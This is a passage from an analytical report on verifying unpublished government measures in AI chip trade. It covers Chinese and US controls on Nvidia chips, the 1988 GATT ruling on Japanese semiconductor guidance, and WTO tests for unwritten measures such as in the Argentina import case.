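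In that version, an Nvidia spokesperson complained on the record of outdated American export controls and of "China's own limits on US imports". On-the-record statements that Chinese limits exist are rare in these episodes. Nvidia has a commercial interest in seeing both removed and did not describe the Chinese limits, but it is well placed to know about them.

Reuters reported that by October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the chips, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. This fits Liu's account, because ordering so many without some assurance would have been a large risk. A year earlier, the internet regulator had made companies cancel orders for a similar product. But demand for computing power was high enough that the three companies might have taken the risk anyway.

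China also regulates AI trade publicly. In October 2026 it published draft export controls on AI technologies, so its secrecy about chip imports looks more like a choice than a general habit. Analysts quoted by Reuters in January thought Beijing wanted leverage before Trump's visit. An unpublished restriction is easier to give up in negotiations because officials can relax it without repealing anything.

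### American letters to single companies

American controls on chip exports rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Part 744 of the regulations authorizes BIS to send is-informed letters when goods might go to a restricted use, such as a supercomputer in China. If officials give notice orally, they must follow it with written notice within two working days.

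BIS has a similar power over connected cars. *"Is-informed" notices*, a section of the online federal code (eCFR), lets BIS notify importers and carmakers individually, or notify larger groups through the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor may be free to sell a similar product to the same customer. A foreign government can read in the regulations that the power to issue these letters exists, but it cannot learn from them which companies have received letters or what the letters cover.

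The April 2025 ban on the H20 took this form. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, which Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing on 15 April. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result.

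A securities filing is much better evidence than an unnamed source, since a company can face penalties for misleading its investors. It is still the company's summary of what officials said. Nvidia also disclosed the letter because the loss was large, and it might not have disclosed one that cost it $5 million.

US officials lifted the ban through another private arrangement. Before the first new licences arrived in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue, a condition that a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives called legally questionable. American officials said the reversal came out of trade talks with China, but Beijing publicly indicated that it was not part of any deal. If the sales had been an international commitment, the two governments would have disagreed about whether anyone had made it.

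### The H200 licences and their conditions

The American decision on the H200, by contrast, was published. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced a presumption that officials would refuse licences for China and Macau with case-by-case review. The change applies to chips with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second and total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H200 that is about 990 × 16, or 15,800.

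The exporter must certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and production for China will not take factory capacity from chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips;
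- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country.

The exporter must also list any remote users in, or with a parent company headquartered in, China and seven other places.

These conditions are public, but checking them requires data that exporters give to BIS and not to the public. One condition limits a chip's shipments to China to half of its shipments for use in the United States. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that Hong Kong counts as part of China under these controls. If there really were 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, and all of them had left the United States under the January rule, Nvidia would have to have shipped at least 1.2 million for use in the United States. BIS can check this against the exporters' data, but China would have to estimate the number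 shipped for US use.

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act bars public release of licence applications, the decisions on them and the licences, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. The responsible committees of Congress can ask for these files, but foreign governments have no such right. Congress has released some tables of licences.

This allows practice to change while the text stays the same. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff in the preceding months to speed up H200 approvals. If they are right, the same application might have had a better chance of approval in October than in February. Outsiders studying this part of US practice rely on press reports with unnamed sources, as they do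 when studying China.

### A gap that a letter had already closed

The clearest American example of a gap between law and practice began with the AI Diffusion Rule. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the rule, which moved this requirement for the most advanced chips into a new worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule.

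Exporters could argue either way about whether the older requirement for Chinese subsidiaries still applied. It had become part of the worldwide requirement, which remained in the federal code but which officials had publicly promised to ignore.

BIS answered a year later, on Sunday 31 May 2026, with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said that the requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters still applied everywhere outside the United States. An unsigned paper dated two days earlier, then circulating in Washington, claimed that "the floodgates have quietly opened". According to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters report, a BIS spokesperson said that the guidance clarified requirements in place since 2023.

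An Nvidia official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because a Commerce Department letter had already clearly required it to get a licence. Nvidia, the largest seller, therefore knew it needed a licence from a letter that its competitors and customers could not read, while everyone else had to interpret a press release.

The number of chips that went through the gap is uncertain. One unnamed industry source estimated hundreds of thousands, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had "very likely" bought at scale. Such purchases are hard to reconcile with a letter stopping Nvidia, which makes the Blackwell processors at issue. The letter may have restricted Nvidia but not the companies that build its chips into servers and resell them. It may also have come late in the year, since the Nvidia official's statement, as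 Reuters reported it, gives no date.

The January rule on the H200 offers some support for BIS's account. The rule, issued four months before the weekend guidance, states that BIS "maintains" a presumption of refusal for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. But that policy covers how BIS judges applications, so it does not settle whether exporters had to apply, which was the point in doubt.

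In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the press release's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule. The Commerce Department should therefore have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO also noted that the wording differed between versions of the release, with "announced" Diffusion Rule repeal in one and "initiated" in another.

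The law that GAO applied exempts a rule from being reported to Congress if it is addressed to one identified company and based on facts specific to that company. An is-informed letter would probably be exempt, though GAO did not consider one. If so, the department has to report a policy if it tells the whole industry, but not if it tells only Nvidia.

The May guidance left some questions open even after it was published. It lets "bona fide operators" of data centres go on using chips they already have until further notice, but it does not define that term, as the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Because the text is public, however, readers can ask about anything unclear. Someone asked BIS whether the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips, and BIS publicly answered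 yes on 17 June in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026).

### The rule of November 2026

BIS tightened its controls in mid-November through an interim final rule, which is binding from the start although the agency invites comments and may revise it. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip prior notice and comment. BIS had done the same with the January rule, so Chinese officials had no formal chance to read either text before it was final.

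The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. In H200s that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

a small part of a modern data centre. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences now, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after the press release.

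In a press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, though readers of the Federal Register would naturally assume the Commerce Department wrote it. The rule also contains what Morrison Foerster call contestable claims about whether earlier data centre projects serving Chinese companies were lawful. A foreign government can read the whole rule and still not know how American officials treated those projects at the time.

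### How far an outsider can check each form

In both countries, outsiders know least about how officials treat individual companies. Outsiders studying the United States usually start from a published text and look for departures from it, but those studying Chinese chip imports also have to work out what the rule is.

| Form | Example | How it became known | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
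| Notices to a range of companies | China, H20, August 2025 | Unnamed sources | Whether sales fell, but not the wording or who received it |
| Instruction to cancel orders | China, RTX Pro 6000D, September 2025 | Unnamed sources | Cancelled orders, with the seller's help |
| Meetings with companies and word to customs agents | China, H200, January 2026 | Unnamed sources, through two outlets | Whether chips cross the border, but not what counts as "necessary" |
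| Case-by-case import licences | China, H200, from August 2026 | Unnamed sources | Arrivals and stockpiles, roughly, but not the quota or the criteria |
| Signal that approval will follow | China, RTX Pro 5500, September 2026 | Two unnamed sources | Whether large orders follow |
| Is-informed letter | United States, H20, April 2025 | The company's securities filing | That this company needs a licence, but not the full text or who else has a letter |
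| Pressure on licensing staff | United States, H200, 2026 | Three unnamed sources | Very little, because the files are confidential |
| Published guidance | United States, 31 May 2026 | BIS website | The full text, including its undefined terms |
| Published rule applied through licences | United States, January and November 2026 | Federal Register | Every condition, but not the applications or most decisions |

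## When an unpublished request counts as an act of the state

Even if Country B learned exactly what A's officials told the purchasing managers, A could reply that the companies made their own decisions. B would have to establish attribution, which means showing that those decisions were acts of the state and not private choices. The closest precedent is a dispute over Japanese chip exports in the 1980s. Japan had made a promise to the United States about export prices and carried it out largely through requests to companies. An international panel had to decide whether those requests amounted to a government restriction. The dispute was mainly about the price of memory chips, so it bears on compute commitments only by analogy.

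### The promise and how Japan carried it out

In 1985 American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, which in this dispute meant exporting chips for less than they cost to make. The United States began anti-dumping cases that could have ended in import duties, then suspended them when the two governments reached an Arrangement on chip trade in September 1986. The details come from *Japan* (1988), a panel report under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed most world trade at the time.

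The Arrangement covered Japanese exports to third countries as well as to the United States. If prices had risen only in the United States, American computer makers would have paid more for chips than their foreign competitors, and American chipmakers would still have faced cheap Japanese chips everywhere else. But the wording on third countries was weak. Japan promised "appropriate actions" under its laws to prevent sales to the United States below a fair value for each company, while for exports elsewhere it promised only to "monitor, as appropriate, cost and export prices" to prevent dumping. Read literally, the second promise required Japan only to monitor prices.

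MITI, the ministry that had clashed with Sumitomo Metals in 1965, monitored producers and exporters and also asked them not to dump. It made these requests at meetings in September 1986 and in March and May 1987. Japan told the panel that the requests had no legal force. It also said that officials explained the likely consequences of ignoring them and repeated the requests to companies that did not comply.

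Exporters had to report their prices to MITI, and producers had to report their costs. A company that filed a false price report, or none, risked a fine of up to 200,000 yen or six months' penal servitude for those responsible. The law did not set the prices, but when a price was "extremely below" cost, MITI informed the company of its concern.

MITI also published quarterly forecasts of supply and demand and expected companies to bring their output roughly into line with them. In February 1987 it revised the forecast and used guidance to cut first-quarter production to 23 per cent below the level of late 1986. For the second quarter it sought a cut of 32 per cent from the same base.

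Chip exports already needed licences under COCOM, the arrangement to keep technology from communist countries. From November 1986 MITI checked prices as part of licensing. Two months later it lowered the threshold for needing a licence from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen per shipment. The number of applications almost doubled, and some took several months to process.

### How the United States judged compliance

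American officials could decide from prices that Japan had failed, without studying MITI's requests. The US Commerce Department compared prices in third countries with its own estimate of fair value. It found that at the end of February 1987, Japanese DRAMs (the main working memory in computers) were selling at an average of 59.4 per cent of fair value, and EPROMs (chips that keep their data without power) at 63.6 per cent. In April, President Ronald Reagan imposed a 100 per cent tariff on certain Japanese products. He lifted part of the sanctions in November, after new data showed that dumping in third countries had stopped.

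This method made attribution unnecessary, because if chips sold too cheaply, it did not matter whether MITI had asked for low prices, tolerated them or tried and failed to stop them. But it turned Japan's promise to monitor prices into a promise that prices would not fall too low. Japan could have done everything the text required and still faced tariffs because its companies ignored MITI.

The figures were also open to argument. Chipmakers' costs fall steeply as they gain experience, so Japan said that a company planning for future output could appear to sell below cost. In a hypothetical case, a chip costs $3 to make today and should cost $2 next year. A company charging $2.20 is selling at 73 per cent of today's cost but may profit over the chip's life. Prices were in dispute too. For a common DRAM in Europe in May 1987, the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European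 Union, gave the panel a price of $2.50. The United States replied that Dataquest, the market analyst behind its own figures, had reported $2.15.

Days before the tariffs, Japan tried to show the United States that it was complying. It wrote in a position paper that it had "exercised administrative guidance to achieve production cutbacks," adopted stricter export licensing, and gone beyond its obligations. The EEC later used this paper as evidence against Japan.

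### The panel's reasoning

The EEC complained that the Japanese measures raised prices for European chip users. It based its main claim on Article XI:1 of GATT, which forbids export restrictions other than duties, taxes and charges. It argued that if non-binding measures never counted, governments that preferred to work informally would escape rules that constrained everyone else.

The panel started with the wording of Article XI:1, which covers restrictions that states apply through quotas, licences "or other measures". Because the article does not refer to laws or regulations, as other parts of GATT do, the panel concluded that a measure could fall under it "irrespective of the legal status of the measure".

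An earlier case had established that a minimum import price is a restriction on imports. The panel saw no reason to treat a minimum export price differently, so a government that stopped companies from exporting below cost was restricting exports even if it set no quota.

The chip panel also had a precedent on administrative guidance, from a dispute over Japan's farm imports. To justify its import restrictions in that case, Japan had needed to show that its government limited domestic production, and it argued that an effective measure counted whether or not it was mandatory. The earlier panel accepted that administrative guidance could be a governmental measure in Japan's circumstances. The chip panel noted that the two cases involved different provisions but thought the earlier one supported its reading.

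It did not follow that every request was a measure. Relations between government and industry range from direct orders to occasional consultation, and the panel accepted that some non-binding requests would fall outside Article XI:1. It set two criteria:

- there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that companies had enough to gain by complying, or to lose by refusing, for a non-binding request to work;
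- the operation of the measures is "essentially dependent on Government action or intervention".

If both held, the panel reasoned, the measures would work like binding requirements and differ from them only in form.

The panel assessed companies' incentives by looking at what they knew. By April 1987 at the latest, they knew that Japan had given the United States an undertaking about low-priced sales, that further sales of this kind would put Japan in breach, with adverse consequences for the country, and that MITI had the data to identify the sellers. This gave them enough reason to conform without a legal order. The standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", so the EEC did not have to prove that any particular company had felt threatened.

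These pressures were not enough by themselves, since some companies carried on as before after the Arrangement took effect. The panel took this as evidence that compliance depended on government action. Between September 1986 and January 1987, when they were less constrained, companies produced and sold more than MITI later considered real demand. MITI then revised the forecast, stepped up its monitoring and required licences for smaller shipments. The panel inferred that MITI was holding back sales that companies would otherwise have made.

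Japan's own statements supported this. The position paper described "recently-ordered production cut-backs" and said that the "exclusive purpose and effect" of the measures was to avoid below-cost sales. Japan also told the panel that if manufacturers pursued their own profits and ignored MITI, "the whole dumping prevention mechanism would collapse". Japan meant that companies cooperated because they understood their long-term interests, but the panel took the remark as confirmation that the system needed MITI.

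The panel concluded that the requests, compulsory price reports, monitoring and forecasts together made up a "coherent system" of export restriction. It did not find that any one of them alone would have been a breach.

The panel ruled on the licence delays separately. Under an earlier decision, an import licence issued on the fifth working day after the application could be treated as automatic, and automatic licensing was not a restriction. Japan had taken up to three months to issue export licences. The panel held that this delay restricted exports, although Japan said it had never refused a licence because of price. This finding is useful to a verifier because it depends on dates that applicants know, not on what officials told anyone.

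The panel gave little weight to market prices because, it said, too many other things affected them, including seasonal demand and exchange rates. There was some evidence that Japanese export prices had risen, but the panel based its judgment on MITI's methods. The United States had judged Japan by prices and had shown almost no interest in those methods.

The EEC lost on another claim about guidance. MITI had written to large chip users and met them to encourage purchases of foreign chips, and the EEC argued that this favoured American suppliers. The panel found no such preference in the guidance. The EEC also argued that Japanese buyers would assume they were supposed to buy American, but the panel dismissed this as conjecture. A complainant that relies on companies anticipating what officials want would probably meet the same objection.

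### Japan's defence

Japan argued that companies had good commercial reasons to raise prices. They had already faced anti-dumping cases in the United States and could face more elsewhere, and those disputes had taught them that a price war would hurt them in the long run. Cutting output also raises a producer's cost per chip, and the producer may raise its prices for that reason alone. In Japan's account, MITI supplied information and reassured each company that its rivals were not cheating, while the companies decided what to charge. GATT governs states, so it would not cover private decisions.

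MITI also had not used the powers that would have made its requests orders. It set no minimum price and punished nobody for ignoring a request. Japan said that the licence delays came from the large number of new applications, and that it had lowered the threshold because exporters were splitting contracts to avoid licensing. It added that its society was "not so feudalistic" that companies would do whatever officials asked. Sumitomo's refusal in 1965 gives that claim some support.

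Japan also warned against relying on companies' complaints about MITI. A manufacturer that had cut production for its own reasons and could no longer fill a foreign customer's order might find it convenient to blame the ministry. The same could be true of a Chinese cloud company explaining to Nvidia why it had cancelled an order.

Although the United States had punished Japan over prices, it sided with Japan on several points. It said that Japanese chip exports had risen significantly since the Arrangement. It also pointed out that the EEC had opened its own anti-dumping investigations, based on prices up to 30 per cent below Japanese companies' costs, and could hardly also complain that prices were artificially high.

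The hardest objection to answer is that companies may have raised prices out of self-interest. American threats grew in early 1987, while MITI was tightening its guidance, and companies that feared tariffs had a reason to raise prices whatever MITI did. The panel's comparison of the two periods cannot separate the effect of the threats from that of the guidance. The position paper supplies much of the missing evidence, because in it Japan credited its own measures. But Japan wrote the paper to avoid sanctions, so it had a strong reason to exaggerate how effective its guidance was. The panel's conclusion still seems right, since the reports, licence checks and production cuts were government acts whatever share of the price rise they caused.

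### Two commitments in conflict

The guidance that Japan used to keep its promise to the United States thus broke its obligations to GATT's other members. In *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*, a Reuters report carried by the *Los Angeles Times*, an unnamed MITI official said Japan told the Americans that the ruling prevented it from continuing any of its measures, but told the Europeans that the ruling covered only the particular combination of measures. "We try to expand our maneuverability, otherwise we will be squeezed," he said.

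A state could face the same conflict over compute. Suppose Country A has a trade agreement with Country C but promises Country B that it will keep accelerators out of C, and does this by telephoning exporters. The records that would best prove to B that A complied would also be C's best evidence that A breached the trade agreement. Country A therefore has a reason to keep few records and to describe the calls differently to each country.

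GATT's members adopted the panel's report in May 1988. According to GATT's *Minutes of Meeting* (1988), Japan said that asking companies not to export below cost was not in itself a breach, and that forecasts were only estimates. The United States stressed that the panel had not condemned any single measure. Hong Kong objected that the ruling was for all the members to interpret, not just one of them.

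Japan announced its changes in March 1989. Raghavan (1989), in *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*, reports that MITI would collect prices only after export and abolish the committee behind the forecasts. MITI would still ask companies not to sell below cost, but "in general terms, and clearly separated from any export control". Other GATT members said they would judge Japan by its practice.

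Japan therefore kept the request but removed much of the pressure behind it. This was a reasonable response to a ruling about a combination of measures, but it made compliance harder for outsiders to check. Every exporter had been able to see the licence delays, whereas a general request at a meeting leaves little evidence. If companies still complied, nobody could easily tell whether they were responding to MITI or had come to prefer higher prices.

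### A looser test, and the general law of attribution

In 1998 a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO), GATT's successor, took a broader view of what counts as a measure. Japan–Film was an American complaint that Japanese policies had kept foreign photographic film out of the market. The panel agreed with the United States that the 1988 incentives test was not the only one possible. It said that non-binding suggestions could have similar effects to binding rules, particularly where government and business worked closely together. It even treated some actions of a private trade body as the government's because of the body's close relationship with Japan's competition authority.

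The United States still lost. It argued mainly that Japan's measures, even if lawful, had deprived it of benefits it could expect from earlier tariff cuts. It had to show only that a measure had contributed more than minimally to that harm, and it failed to do so. A looser definition of a measure makes it easier for a complainant to show that one exists, but the complainant must still prove what the measure did. The panel also took its broadest view of what counts as a measure in this unusual type of complaint, so a later tribunal might be stricter with an ordinary claim of breach.

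Outside trade law, the usual starting point is the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under article 4, what a state's officials do in their official role is the state's own act. Three other articles deal with people and companies outside the government:

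- article 5 covers a body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a trade association with legal power to allocate import quotas, when it uses that power;
- article 8 covers people or companies that in fact act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control;
- article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own.

The relevant article depends on what A promised. If A promised not to ask companies to avoid foreign chips, the official's request is A's act under article 4, and B only has to prove that he made it. If A promised not to restrict imports, B must also show that the request worked as a restriction, which the 1988 criteria can help establish. If A promised that its cloud companies would not boycott B's chips, the companies' own conduct is at issue, and B would probably need article 8 to attribute it to A.

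Article 8 can be hard to satisfy. In a 1986 case, the International Court of Justice declined to treat abuses by Nicaraguan rebels as American acts because the evidence did not show that the United States, which had financed and helped to train the rebels, controlled the operations in question. Commercial pressure is a very different subject, but the case suggests that giving someone strong incentives is not the same as directing what they do. State ownership of a company is not normally enough either. Article 11 requires more than approval. A minister who says he is pleased that companies are buying domestic chips has not adopted their decision as the state's, but he may have done so if he announces that the boycott is government policy.

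### The H200 instructions

China is a WTO member, and GATT Article XI:1 covers imports as well as exports. The 1988 panel's reasoning could therefore apply directly to the January 2026 instructions not to buy Nvidia's H200, even without a compute commitment. However, China could invoke the treaty's exception for essential security interests, and the United States would be an awkward complainant because it restricts sales of the same chip.

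If the press reports are accurate, both criteria seem to be met. Technology companies depend on Chinese authorities for import approvals and much else, which gives them a strong incentive to follow a severe warning. Their earlier orders, reportedly for more than two million chips, are evidence that they would have bought far more without government intervention. The Japanese companies' high output in late 1986 was the same kind of evidence. The reported instruction to customs agents is an even simpler case, because a restriction enforced by customs does not depend on whether buyers feel free to ignore advice.

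The ruling on licence delays also helps with the ambiguous phrase "unless necessary". By analogy with the Japanese licences, a system in which officials approve purchases case by case is not automatic, so it restricts imports even if they eventually approve some purchases. A complainant could use the dates when companies applied and when chips crossed the border, without knowing how officials defined necessity.

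Proving the facts would probably be harder than meeting the legal test, and it would be much harder than in 1988. Japan described its guidance in writing to the United States and explained to the panel how it worked. China has published nothing comparable about the H200, and the press accounts rest on unnamed sources.

### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

An instruction that Nvidia reportedly gave data centre operators in 2026 shows the opposite problem, a private restriction that fits government policy. In early November the *Financial Times*, citing five people, reported that Nvidia had told operators to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia's sales and regional teams gave the instruction orally, and it applied only to new contracts.

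InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), summarizing the same story, says that Nvidia's teams also checked compliance. But Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) cites a report by The Information, based on three sources, that Nvidia had not applied the 49% limit rigidly. Nvidia had also begun to ask operators who would use the chips. An operator in Singapore told the *Financial Times* that finding enough non-Chinese customers was difficult.

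The exact terms are uncertain. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, describes a threshold for revenue from outside China, while the other accounts refer to services sold to non-Chinese companies. These are different limits. A Chinese company that rents chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia may generate revenue outside China, but it is still a Chinese customer. Prices matter too. If an operator sells 51 per cent of its capacity to non-Chinese customers, and Chinese customers pay 20 per cent more for the rest, the non-Chinese share of revenue is

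51 ÷ (51 + 49 × 1.2) = 46 per cent.

The operator would meet a limit on services but miss one on revenue.

No public evidence shows that the US government asked for either version. Stan, InternetUA and Radar Digital all attribute the instruction to Nvidia, and none mentions a government request. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. It said in a statement that American policy encourages cloud providers to build on American technology, which sounds more like an argument for selling widely than an explanation for a limit.

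A private request remains possible. The US Commerce Department had already sent Nvidia at least one letter, which competitors could not read, about Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that officials were drafting restrictions on Chinese use of chips in other countries, and its later article *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people who said the rule was nearly ready. Officials disagreed about the rule. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that Commerce had delayed action for a year despite pressure from the Treasury. A request from either department would be an act of the United States under article 4, even if the other department opposed it.

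Nvidia also had its own reasons. Prosecutors had charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of its AI servers into China, so Nvidia, as a supplier, might have wanted to know more about its customers. It might also have hoped that a voluntary limit would discourage officials from imposing a stricter one.

The rule that Commerce published on 16 November is weak evidence that officials had not asked Nvidia to apply it early. Its licensing threshold for serving Chinese companies is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Under Nvidia's limit, an operator with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times that threshold. If officials had wanted Nvidia to apply the coming rule early, they would probably have asked for a limit closer to its terms, though they could have made a looser request as a temporary measure.

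Nvidia's dependence on export licences gives it ample incentive to do what officials want, which meets the first of the 1988 criteria. But no known government act explains the 51 per cent figure, so the evidence does not meet the second. Article 8 would not apply for the same reason, and article 11 would apply only if the US government adopted the limit as its own. On present evidence, the limit is Nvidia's private choice, made while the government was preparing restrictions.

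*Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that once the rule was public, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. A Chinese official who heard of that warning could trace it to a published text. An operator may have turned away the same Chinese customer because of the earlier, unpublished instruction, but the official would have had no government act to point to.

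## How trade tribunals establish that an unwritten rule exists

If Country B proves that an official in Country A told one purchasing manager not to buy foreign chips, A can reply that the official was dealing with one company's problem. To show that A restricts chip imports generally, B needs evidence that the official was applying an unwritten rule. WTO tribunals have had to look for such rules in disputes over cars, rice, genetically modified crops and patents. Their tests apply directly to chip imports, because GATT covers trade in goods, but only by analogy to most other compute commitments.

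### What the complaining government must prove

A WTO panel, usually of three people, hears a dispute first. Until 2019 the losing side could appeal on points of law to a standing Appellate Body. The complaining government must produce enough evidence to raise a presumption that its claim is true, which the other government must then rebut.

The Appellate Body set out a test for unwritten rules in 2006, in a European complaint about American anti-dumping duties. The US Commerce Department used a method called zeroing. Suppose a foreign company makes two sales in the United States, one at $10 below its home price and one at $10 above. On average it is not dumping. Under zeroing, the department counted the second sale as zero instead of minus $10, and so found average dumping of $5. No regulation required this, although the department's standard computer program did it. In that case, US–Zeroing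 (EC), the Appellate Body held that a government challenging an unwritten rule must clearly establish:

- attribution to the other state;
- its precise content;
- its general and prospective application, meaning that it covers more than particular cases and will apply in future.

The WTO Appellate Body loosened the test for proving an unwritten measure in its *Argentina* (2015) report on import restrictions. It said that a complainant must always prove the measure's precise content and that the measure is attributable to the responding government. The complainant must prove general and prospective application only if it describes the measure as a rule or norm. A government that challenges "ongoing conduct" must instead show that the conduct has been repeated and is likely to continue. One that challenges a single measure made up of several parts must show how the parts work together and how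 the whole differs from its parts. Because the complainant chooses how to describe the measure, it has some choice over what it must prove.

The European Union, the United States and Japan described Argentina's import restrictions as a single unwritten measure with "systematic" and "continued" application. "Systematic" meant that officials applied the measure as part of an organised effort, not sporadically. "Continued" meant that they were already applying it and would keep doing so until the policy changed. *Argentina–Import Measures*, a legal and economic study of the case by Conconi and Schepel (2017), finds no real difference between these terms and "general" and "prospective". The Appellate Body came close to agreeing, but it noted that the panel had not found the measure to be as secure and predictable as a rule usually is. This leaves some room to bring a complaint about guidance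 that officials can change at will.

### Argentina's deals with importers

From 2009 at the latest, Argentine officials made companies accept conditions before they could import goods or receive certain benefits. The WTO's *Argentina* panel report of 2014 identifies five requirements:

- to export goods worth at least as much as the company's imports;
- to reduce the volume or value of imports;
- to use more Argentine parts and materials;
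- to invest in Argentina;
- to keep profits in the country.

No law, regulation or administrative act contained these requirements. Officials told each company separately what they wanted, and the company then signed an agreement or wrote a letter promising to do it. The requirements varied by company, and no company could know in advance which ones officials would choose.

Conconi and Schepel recount that Porsche's local importer agreed to export olives and Malbec wine. Nissan exported soy flour, and the tyre maker Pirelli exported honey. A company with nothing to export could count an exporter's sales as its own by paying the exporter 5 to 15 per cent of their value. For a company importing $100 million of cars, this fee worked like an extra tariff of $5 million to $15 million.

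Some of the episodes resemble the reported meetings about Nvidia's H200. In May 2010 the Secretary of Domestic Trade met supermarket representatives and told them to stop importing goods that Argentina also produced. In September 2011 newspapers reported that customs was holding more than a million imported books. Within a few months the book and publishing associations had promised to balance their trade, which the press described as the condition for releasing the books. Japan also cited reports of intimidation, including one that the secretary had put a handgun on the table during a meeting.

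From February 2012 almost all importers also had to file an online declaration before bringing goods in. Several agencies could block a declaration by entering an "observation", and importers had to find out which agency had done so. Officials sometimes lifted an observation only after the importer promised to export more. The declaration system had a published legal basis, so the complainants challenged it separately. The Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that it restricted imports.

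### What counted as evidence

The WTO panel received about 900 exhibits, more than 90 per cent of them from the complainants. It weighed each kind of evidence separately before considering all the evidence together.

| Evidence | What the complainants had | How the panel treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Press articles | Reports from many Argentine newspapers, magazines and websites | Useful for unwritten measures, especially where other evidence agreed |
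| Officials' statements | Speeches by the president and ministers, and notes on government websites | Important when consistent and within the official's own area |
| Sworn or notarised statements | A notary's account of eight documents, and statements by executives of unnamed companies | Admissible, with caution |
| Earnings calls | 17 transcripts in which companies discussed their results with investors | Admissible; Argentina did not dispute the facts |
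| Surveys | Five, including one that went to over three million companies and drew 45 replies | Background only |
| Advice to importers | Notes from consultants and chambers of commerce on what officials were demanding | Possibly better than press articles, because specialists wrote them for specialist readers |

Argentina objected to the complainants' press articles, arguing that journalism was only opinion and that two media groups hostile to the government influenced much of the press. The panel asked whether this applied to 28 other outlets. Argentina replied in general terms and said that at least eight of them only compiled material from elsewhere, which was a reasonable warning that one story could be counted several times. But Argentina had also submitted press articles, including at least one from a group it objected to, and it offered no evidence that the complainants' articles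 were wrong.

The officials' statements were probably the most damaging evidence against Argentina. Its ministers were proud of their deals with carmakers and had announced them on government websites. Argentina argued that a president's speeches had no legal force, but the panel was more interested in what the statements revealed about policy. It cited the International Court of Justice's view that officials' statements are especially valuable when they admit facts unfavourable to their own state.

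Trade statistics would have been misleading. Argentina showed that its imports rose by 77 per cent between 2009 and 2012, from $38.7 billion to $68.5 billion. Conconi and Schepel found no clear fall in imports from the complainants that they could link to the restrictions. Large companies, which account for most trade, could make deals and keep importing, while smaller ones may have given up. A government that had promised only to keep total imports above some level could have run this system without breaking its promise.

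### The documents that Argentina withheld

The agreements and letters would have been the best evidence. The panel found evidence of at least 29 agreements, including one with Porsche, and asked for copies three times between September and December 2013. Argentina did not deny that the agreements existed, but said it had no obligation to make the complainants' case for them.

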